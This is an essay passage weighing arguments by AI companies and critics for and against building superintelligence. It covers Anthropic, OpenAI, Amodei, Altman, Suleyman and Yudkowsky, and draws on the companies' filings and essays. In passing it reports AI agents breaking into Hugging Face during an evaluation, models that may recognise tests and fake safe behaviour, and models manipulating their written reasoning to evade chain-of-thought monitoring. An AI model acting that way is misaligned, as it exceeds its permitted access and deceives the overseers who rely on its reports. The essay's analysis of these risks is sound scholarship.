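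The founders gave their explanation two years later, in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They noted that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that models improve predictably as they get bigger and train on more data, as several of them had helped to show in 2019. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. It warned that people might be unable to tell whether a system cleverer than they are has the right aims, much as a novice at chess cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also warned that rapid change could disrupt economies and governments, and set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

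Despite the risks, Anthropic built frontier models, the most capable of their time, because it believed safety research needed them. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow, since they are worried about future models. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

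Anthropic added in a footnote that using another company's model through its public interface would not be enough, because research on a model's internals and its training requires developing the model in-house. Without this claim, the reasons above support research on frontier models but not a new company to train them, because an existing developer could give outside researchers access. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators in 2026, under a plan to give them much the same access as employees. But that access depends on Anthropic's consent, and safety researchers in 2023 had little reason to expect any developer to offer them something similar.

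Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could bring dangerous technology sooner, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It tried to limit this acceleration by generally not publishing its work on capabilities. It also trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until competitors had nearly caught up.

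Anthropic wanted frontier models partly because large models keep developing abilities their makers don't expect. For instance, models could barely add three-digit numbers until a slightly larger one got 80 per cent of the sums right. When Anthropic employees discussed the post with readers on LessWrong, one commenter argued that a prudent company would respond to this unpredictability by stopping scaling and working out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, since nobody could predict when a dangerous ability would appear. Another reader returned to the thread in 2026 and called this research a sad missed opportunity, because new abilities had become so much harder to define than adding numbers that the research might no longer be possible.

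### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It divided the range of possibilities into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already nearly sufficient, and the main remaining dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in international power. Anthropic would then matter less, though it could speed up the benefits. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic hoped to find safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, because people cannot dictate values to a system more capable than themselves. Anthropic accepted that in this case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Its job would be to collect evidence that safety methods fail and warn the world,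 so that institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. If safety were only close to unsolvable, it might be right to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

One Anthropic employee said on LessWrong that the company's views averaged out to a roughly even spread across these possibilities. The employee wrote that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it. Still, Anthropic was putting more of its research into the easier scenarios because it thought it could do the most good there, perhaps by raising the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent.

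However, a company in the pessimistic scenario may not be able to tell that it is in one. Anthropic wrote that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test may be safe, or it may be capable enough to recognise the tests and fake safe behaviour. Anthropic thought that most methods had almost no hope of distinguishing these cases. It hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs, could do so, but called this a "big, risky bet". Its plan for the pessimistic scenario therefore relied on a method that might not work in time. The commenter who wanted scaling to stop also complained that a company with no firm view of the odds can answer any objection by appealing to a different scenario.

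### OpenAI's gradual release and DeepMind's head start

Altman had published *Planning for AGI and beyond* twelve days before Anthropic's post. He wrote that society could not stop AGI forever and should not want to, because its benefits would be so great. OpenAI would instead release increasingly powerful systems gradually, so that people and institutions could adapt while the stakes were low and nobody would have to get everything right the first time. He agreed with Anthropic that the best safety work uses the most capable models, and he wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. He also expected AGI projects would need to slow down together at critical moments. Later that year, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky as well as difficult, as The Independent reported in *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence'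 is impossible to stop*.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2015 story about household atomic bombs, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He pointed out that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait for people to get used to it and for researchers to learn what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

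Alexander then tried to make better arguments on OpenAI's behalf. In one, careful developers have a lead of perhaps two years, which they can give up at any time to do safety work. Slowing down now would give researchers two extra years with weak chatbots, while waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two extra years with systems much more like the ones they fear. The developers should therefore go at full speed until then. A second argument is that research now will use up the easy improvements in software, so later progress will depend on enormous computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

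He was sceptical of both. DeepMind had lost its lead to OpenAI, and within a few months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Alignment researchers told him they were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also requires companies to use their lead for safety just when they could use it to release lucrative products.

DeepMind had a simpler case in its early years because it had no serious rival to outrun or set an example for. Alexander recalls that people worried about alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, and hoped that DeepMind could go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Hassabis may not have shared this hope, though it fits the ethics agreement that he and his co-founders reached with Google. Since OpenAI arrived as a rival in 2015, anyone making the case has had to explain how a company can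 be careful during a race.

### Building for defence

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), a much more worried defence of continuing to develop AI. He expects that AI progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and he fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

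Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, some agents will pursue aims of their own, and AI may help people engineer pathogens. He argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

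Bostrom's 2003 case for building superintelligence early also rested on defence, but against other inventions. Pachocki wants protection from AI itself, which makes his argument weaker in one respect. It works only if dangerous AI will come from elsewhere anyway, and each advance by the defenders may also help attackers through theft, imitation or accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. The defensive systems would also have to be aligned, and Pachocki does not think any company has solved alignment.

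Pachocki has other reasons for not simply stopping. He looks forward to new therapies and material abundance, and he believes that progress in alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. His main example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI could develop this only once it had models that reasoned in that way. But he also reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less as models advance, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

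Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, writes that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But OpenAI concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a reply also called *An Alien Mind*, cites Pachocki's remark that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has other priorities. Developers evidently have some choice about which abilities to advance. Mowshowitz would rather they chose mathematics or medicine than self-improvement, but thinks that competition pushes them towards self-improvement.

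### The race to the top

Anthropic's current statement of the case is the opening of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which goes on to propose legislation. Amodei argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold a model back. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, so he thinks people should ask how to build AI, and not only whether to build it.

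Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed, but whether to build still depends on whether the lowest risk developers can realistically achieve is low enough, and he doesn't estimate that risk. He also has to explain how one careful company can reduce the danger from all the others. He argues that it can start what he calls a race to the top, in which one developer's good practices push its competitors to match them. This is meant to counteract a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety work to keep up.

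Amodei illustrates this with recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few people do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

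The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei does not name any practice or company here, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure should work best for practices that recruits can see and admire. A company that quietly delays a training run for several months gets little recruiting benefit, and may lose recruits who want to work on the most capable model.

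Amodei acknowledges a problem with the strategy. A leading company has more power to pull the others upward, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field but not lead it, to avoid making the race worse. If that second-hand account is accurate, Anthropic has since become more willing to lead. Amodei grants that the company has made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy and says it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

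He still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are great. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". For now, he wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period.

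### The builders' incentives

An early objection to *Core views on AI safety* came from the software researcher Andy Matuschak. In *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes from April 2023, he complained that the company never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, or its own. He thought all of them would have enormous reasons to speed up, and that any claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also saw no explanation of how Anthropic would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety work.

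Matuschak quoted a similar complaint from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Habryka thought the plan came down to good people gaining influence and then being more careful than everyone else. He wrote that it could work, but only if Anthropic's leaders were trustworthy; otherwise, the world had merely gained another competitor in an arms race. He felt he could judge their character barely better than that of the people who had run FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

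Anthropic had already conceded that working on AI might have biased its forecasts, and had written that the tension between safety and speed influenced its governance and hiring. Amodei later answered Matuschak's question about other laboratories with his idea of a race to the top. On incentives, the company's closest reply is its legal structure, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes for investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust intended to be financially disinterested elects most of the board, and the seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters.

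OpenAI gave a similar answer in 2023, pointing to the cap on its investors' returns and the nonprofit that governed it. In October 2025, it added a notice that this description of its structure was out of date.

Anthropic's structure addresses part of Matuschak's objection by limiting what outside shareholders can demand. It does much less about the founders' wish to win, the employees' stake in the company's success or the cost of computing. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and McQue reports critics' view that going public will test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Nolan found that the filing warned investors that the company's own technology could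 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

### Five claims to test

The case for careful developers relies on five claims that evidence could support or undermine:

1. Others will build superintelligence anyway. It is hard to deny that the rest would carry on if one company gave up. Whether companies and governments acting together could prevent or long delay superintelligence is much less clear, and a lasting agreement to slow down would be strong evidence that they could.
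2. Careful researchers need to train frontier models themselves. This would be doubtful if the most useful safety research turned out to come from older models, or from outsiders with good access to other people's.
3. Good practice spreads. To justify a new company, it must also reduce the danger by more than the extra competition increases it, so a list of practices that rivals copied would be only half the evidence.
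4. The benefits are large. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth, "if managed well".
5. The builder would stop if the evidence required it. People outside the company can check this only if it says in advance what evidence would be enough and who would decide.

Some of these claims weaken one another. As in the older argument, the benefits of superintelligence are a weaker reason for Anthropic to build it if others will do so anyway, unless Anthropic's involvement makes a good outcome more likely or brings it sooner.

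The promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with the belief that others will continue. If Anthropic decided that nobody could build superintelligence safely and stopped, it would expect less careful companies to carry on. Its reasons for staying, such as influence over competitors and access to frontier models, would then seem even more pressing. In 2023 Anthropic addressed this problem by promising to raise the alarm so that the world could stop everyone. It also said that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Amodei promised in 2026 that Anthropic itself would stop, but only if it came to believe that safe building was impossible, so a lack of evidence either way would not be enough to make it stop.

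Mowshowitz infers from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, Amodei announced some unilateral first steps, but they fall well short of stopping. A company that stopped alone would give up the influence it was founded to have, so the promise is easiest to believe if its competitors would stop too.

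## The optimistic essays of 2024 and 2025

Between September 2024 and November 2025, the leaders of four AI companies published six essays about the good that superintelligence could do. Altman wrote three of them: *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), *Three Observations* (February 2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. That November Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. The case for building superintelligence depends partly on how large the benefits are, and these essays contain the builders' own estimates.

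| Essay | Benefit promised | Danger named | Share of text on danger | Reason for not abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | Shared prosperity, personal tutors, better health care, a repaired climate | Disrupted labour markets; wars over scarce computing power | About 10% | The benefits are so large that people owe it to themselves to manage the risks |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Cures for most diseases, longer lives, fast growth in poor countries | AI-powered authoritarianism; people without economic value; misalignment in passing | About 5% | Market forces make AI seem inevitable, and democracies must lead |
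| *Three Observations* | Faster science, cheaper goods, more power for individuals | Mass surveillance; capital gaining at labour's expense | About 8% | None stated directly; more investment will keep paying off |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Abundant intelligence and energy, rapid discovery | Misalignment; lost jobs; concentrated control | About 8%, or 15% with the whole two-step plan | None stated; takeoff has already begun |
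| *Personal Superintelligence* | An assistant that serves each person's own goals | Unspecified safety concerns; AI that replaces people | About 4% | None stated; superintelligence is "in sight" |
| *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | AI companions, expert medical diagnosis, clean energy | Loss of control over systems that keep improving themselves | About 20% | Progress would be much harder without AI, and limited systems can be safer |

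The shares are based on rough counts of the words each writer devotes to harms and ways to prevent them. Amodei's essay is longer than the other five combined, and five per cent of it is about as long as Zuckerberg's whole letter.

Amodei is also the only one who explains why he usually avoids writing about AI's benefits. He writes that market forces will deliver most of them whatever he does, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. He thinks AI companies that dwell on benefits sound like propagandists, and that their leaders can start to sound like prophets. He also thinks the science-fiction tone of much writing about the far future makes people take its claims less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he believes fear is not enough to motivate people and that they need something to fight for. His first reason makes it harder to justify any one company by these benefits.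 If most of them will arrive without Anthropic, the company has to justify itself by what it does about the risks.

### How much faster progress could go

Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly assumed that a much cleverer researcher would solve problems much faster. Amodei tries to estimate how much faster. He writes about "powerful AI", a term he uses instead of AGI, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, separately or together, each thinking and acting 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He assumes that such a system exists and asks what would happen in the following 5 to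 10 years.

He does not expect it to transform the world in days, and he does not accept that better thinking would make little difference. His reasoning comes from economics, where adding more of one input helps only until another runs short. An air force with too few planes gains little from extra pilots. Once intelligence is plentiful, he expects five other things to limit progress:

- **The speed of the world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
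- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, however clever its designer.

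AI could loosen some of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Amodei expects the same limits to apply to recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that these limits will make this matter less than people imagine.

Altman gives no comparable account of limits. In *The Gentle Singularity* he calls intelligence and energy the fundamental constraints on human progress, and writes that with abundant supplies of both and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He imagines that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, whereas Amodei uses high-energy physics to illustrate how little extra intelligence might achieve without new data.

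### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's best-known forecast is that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He starts from the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

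He argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began as afterthoughts with little funding. He therefore guesses that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast.

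He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and researchers must repeat their experiments. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years than to 100 years in one. He thinks AI could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but some delays would last about as long no matter how much work was under way.

Amodei expects new treatments to get through clinical trials quickly because he thinks trials are slow largely for one reason, which is that most new drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. This argument is least convincing for ageing, which takes decades. Amodei hopes researchers will find reliable biological markers that show early whether a drug slows ageing, but he concedes in a footnote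 that people might double the human lifespan within the period he describes without yet knowing it.

His specific predictions include preventing and treating nearly all natural infectious disease, preventing Alzheimer's and curing most mental illness. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more. He presents much of this as an acceleration of existing trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, which would reduce them by 87 per cent over a century, so a 95 per cent reduction in that time would require a somewhat faster decline. He projects that life expectancy will double to 150 because it nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that much of that earlier gain came from saving children from disease, and that the next would have to come from slowing ageing.

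Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, informed by his years as a biologist. Even if he is right about the discoveries, ten times as many research tools would not necessarily produce ten times as many treatments, because somebody still has to develop, test and manufacture each treatment. Amodei answers that medicine has an unusually good record of getting new inventions into use.

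He is less sure that the benefits would reach the poor. He thinks perhaps half of the health gains could spread to the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. If population growth is ignored, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, so catching up would take the full decade.

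### Reasons for carrying on

The older writers argued that abstention was impossible or too costly, and most of these essays spend little time on it. In *Three Observations* Altman gives an economic reason to expect continued investment. He observes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If I is intelligence and R is resources, then

I = log R, so R = eᴵ.

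Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the cost. He also observes that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as it rises. If so, each step yields more value per dollar than the one before, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

He supports the claim about resources with scaling laws (the measured relationships between a model's size and its performance) and the claim about prices with OpenAI's own prices. He gives no evidence for the claim about value, though his conclusion depends on it. If value grew only as fast as cost, each further step would return no more per dollar than the last. The calculation also leaves out harm, so while it might explain why investors will keep paying for larger models, it cannot show that the models are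 worth their risks.

Four months later Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and takeoff is the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. As evidence, he says that scientists report being two or three times more productive with AI, and that researchers can use existing tools to build better AI systems. He calls this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguishes it from an AI that rewrites its own code without human help. He adds that profits pay for more datacentres, and that robots may one day build more robots.

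Fortune (2025) reported heated debate about the claim on social media and said new research suggested Altman might be right. The economist Robin Hanson asked why scientists' wages had not doubled or tripled if their productivity had. Mowshowitz replied, with help from an OpenAI model, that wages can lag years behind a change in technology. Altman's evidence supports a feedback loop, but people could slow it down because they still choose which systems to train and how much to spend. This makes the event horizon a misleading comparison.

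Amodei gives a reason that Good would have recognised from the Cold War. He expects AI to favour health, but sees no strong reason to think it will also favour democracy and peace. It could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, and he considers AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He therefore proposes an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for advanced AI, scales up quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

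This plan gives democracies a reason to hurry that is unrelated to curing disease. If a rival is close behind, they risk losing their lead by slowing down, unless they can slow the rival too. The plan also assumes that the coalition's own systems will do what their makers intend. Amodei acknowledges that the plan would require extraordinarily wise decisions about when to make threats and when to make offers.

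### From distant galaxies to people now alive

The largest numbers in the older argument came from Bostrom's estimate of future lives among the stars, most of them minds running on computers. Amodei does not expect human minds to be copied into computers within the 5 to 10 years he considers, and he criticises writers who dwell on that and on space exploration. The benefits he describes would reach patients and poor countries within a decade or so. Suleyman writes about diagnosis, education and cheap energy, and Zuckerberg writes about AI helping people be better friends. Altman still mentions space colonies, but he writes more about work and prosperity.

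This is mostly a change of emphasis, since Bostrom and Kurzweil also wrote about disease, but it greatly affects how much is lost through delay. A ten-year pause made almost no difference in Bostrom's cosmic calculation. If the value lies in cures for people who are ill now, the same pause does serious harm, because many of them will die before it ends. Amodei raises the stakes further by suggesting that people who live to 150 might survive until further advances let them live as long as they want. The same possibility was the reason for speed in Bostrom's person-affecting view.

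Much of the case for caution still holds, because a catastrophe would also kill the patients a faster cure would save. None of the six essays calculates how much risk a faster cure would justify. Amodei comes closest to an answer when he writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, which makes reducing them the first priority.

Many of the present-day benefits might be achievable without a general superintelligence, which was hardly a possibility with the cosmic ones. Suleyman proposes something like this. His "humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems for particular fields, with limited autonomy, which he believes would be easier to control. His example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that reached 85 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where he says human doctors manage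 about 20 per cent at most. Solving published cases is much easier than discovering treatments, and Suleyman describes MAI-DxO as an "orchestrator", so its success may depend on the general abilities of the models it coordinates. Amodei would probably expect narrow tools to achieve less. He wants a virtual biologist that designs experiments and invents methods, and he says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI would merely analyse data.

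### Where the danger went

In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but in *The Intelligence Age* his only worked example of a downside is disrupted labour markets. He expects most jobs to change slowly and doesn't fear that people will run out of things to do, since nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. He also warns that if we don't build enough chips and energy capacity, AI will become a resource that countries fight over and that mostly serves the rich. Altman (2025) made a similar case for more computing power in a September blog post, writing that ten gigawatts might let AI cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose between them.

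Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) complained that Altman "doesn't even bother to counter the fears" about AI. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler listed possible explanations for the essay's timing, including OpenAI's new reasoning model and a funding round of more than $6 billion. Altman may have had any of these in mind, but an essay that helps to raise money can still be sincere.

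In *Three Observations*, Altman weighs safety against individual freedom. He accepts that some safety limits will be unpopular, but wants to lean towards empowering individuals, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI to control their people.

*The Gentle Singularity* proposes a two-step plan that starts with misalignment. First, developers should solve the alignment problem, so that they can guarantee AI systems work towards what people collectively want over the long term. Altman's example of misalignment is the social media feed, which satisfies a user's wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what the user wants in the long run. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country have too much of it. Society would set broad limits, and users would have a lot of freedom within them.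 Altman expects mistakes but believes that society is resilient and will learn.

Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanks Altman for publishing his views, but objects that Altman proposes to solve alignment without saying how, or even suggesting that it might be hard. Mowshowitz also thinks the two steps conflict. If every system acts on what humanity collectively wants, users are not free to direct their systems as they like, and if they are free, someone has to explain what keeps those systems aligned. He also doubts that power would stay widely spread when the most capable agents are machines.

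Altman's reference to broad limits answers part of this, since a system could obey its user within rules that apply to everyone. But he leaves those rules to a conversation society hasn't had yet. He also doesn't say what OpenAI should do if alignment takes much longer than expected. Putting alignment first protects people only if developers hold back superintelligence until they have solved alignment, and Altman doesn't promise this in the essay.

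Other readers disagreed about the social media example. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, worried more about being unable to give a superintelligence any goal at all than about giving it a short-term one. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, thought Altman was wildly optimistic but had roughly the right target, because the ability to align a system to any goal includes the ability to align it to a long-term one. Mowshowitz pointed out that feeds already do what their owners want. The companies know how to serve their users better and choose not to, so the example is partly about whose wishes an AI should follow.

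Mowshowitz also disputed Altman's confidence that people can adapt to almost anything. He wrote that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or compete with machines that do every new job better. He used chess to challenge the idea that humans and machines will gradually merge. For a short time, people working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but then the people added nothing.

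Altman's supporters also saw his message as an effort to reassure the public, as shown by the title of *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter essay for readers who favour growth and progress. The essay calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and raises the question of whether his timeline is too optimistic. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarises his thesis as AI being all upside. That overstates his position, since he writes about whole classes of jobs disappearing and puts alignment first in his plan.

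Zuckerberg says less about danger than anyone else. He devotes 26 of about 616 words to safety. He writes that superintelligence will raise new concerns, and that Meta must be rigorous about them and careful about what it releases as open source. He seems more worried by other companies' plans to automate all valuable work, which he says would leave humanity living on a "dole". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read the safety passage as a sign that Meta might share fewer of its models. Keeping a model private could reduce misuse but would also protect an expensive investment, and Zuckerberg does not say what risk would make Meta do it. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, asked why his pitch felt so underwhelming given the sums involved.

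Suleyman, by contrast, is the most cautious. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, and that every company and government would have to succeed at this continually. Until someone has an answer, he wants to consider paths away from superintelligence as well as towards it, and he says that people should reject any technology that fails to serve humanity. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) quotes him as calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

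But Suleyman also promises to build his limited kind of superintelligence, and says it will serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". This is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knows how to contain such systems, unless limiting them to particular fields removes most of the danger. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI, though Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in such a race. He acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and calls for companies and governments to coordinate.

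Amodei's low score in the table reflects his essay but not his wider views. He sets out to describe a world in which "everything goes right", and he mentions an unaligned AI only to say that it would bring the discussion back to risks. He later devoted a companion essay to the dangers, as Mowshowitz describes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz thought *Machines of Loving Grace*, like Altman's essay, dismissed the hard questions of how to reach a good future and what it should look like. The criticism is fairer on how to reach a good future than on what it should look like, because Amodei discusses at length what people might do without economically useful work. He concludes that comparative advantage will protect them for a while but not for ever, and that nobody has yet designed a good replacement for the present economy.

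### Forecasts against the end of 2026

Altman predicted that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they have. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

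Altman's forecast for software was too modest. In *Three Observations*, he asked readers to imagine an agent that, with plenty of supervision, could eventually do most tasks that would take an engineer with a few years' experience up to a couple of days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. Translating an existing program is an unusually well-defined job, but this one was far larger than the tasks Altman described.

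Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. The mathematical results meet the part of his definition about proving unsolved theorems, but they don't show that AI is better than the best people at writing novels or directing experiments. The medical benefits that matter most to his argument remain untested, because he dated them from the arrival of powerful AI. Even if it came this year, they would not be due until between 2031 and 2036.

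Altman forecasts robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. His most famous prediction, in *The Intelligence Age*, was that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, took this to be sooner than many people expect. If "a few thousand" means two to five thousand, superintelligence would arrive between 2030 and 2038. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026. Altman already sounds as though he considers the matter nearly settled. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence.

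Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* ends with the hope that the world will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. Thirteen months after the essay was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

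## The view that no one should build it yet

Many people who want to stop the companies share their hopes for the technology. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was one of the sources of the promise-and-peril argument, and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement on the book's website, they write that they would "consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky adds that he spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, until he saw that alignment would not happen automatically.

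Supporters of such a ban accept that superintelligence could bring vast benefits or end in disaster. They believe that developers, however careful, cannot reduce the danger enough with present methods, and that it is possible to refrain from building it.

### Why care may not be enough yet

The book's title leaves out a qualification. A sympathetic LessWrong *Book review* restates the thesis as applying to conditions like today's and techniques close to current ones. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

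Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well in training. They argue that while a system is weak, many different inner aims could produce the same good behaviour, and its makers cannot tell which aims it has. Those aims may lead to different behaviour later, when the system has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because sweetness meant energy. Those people's descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy.

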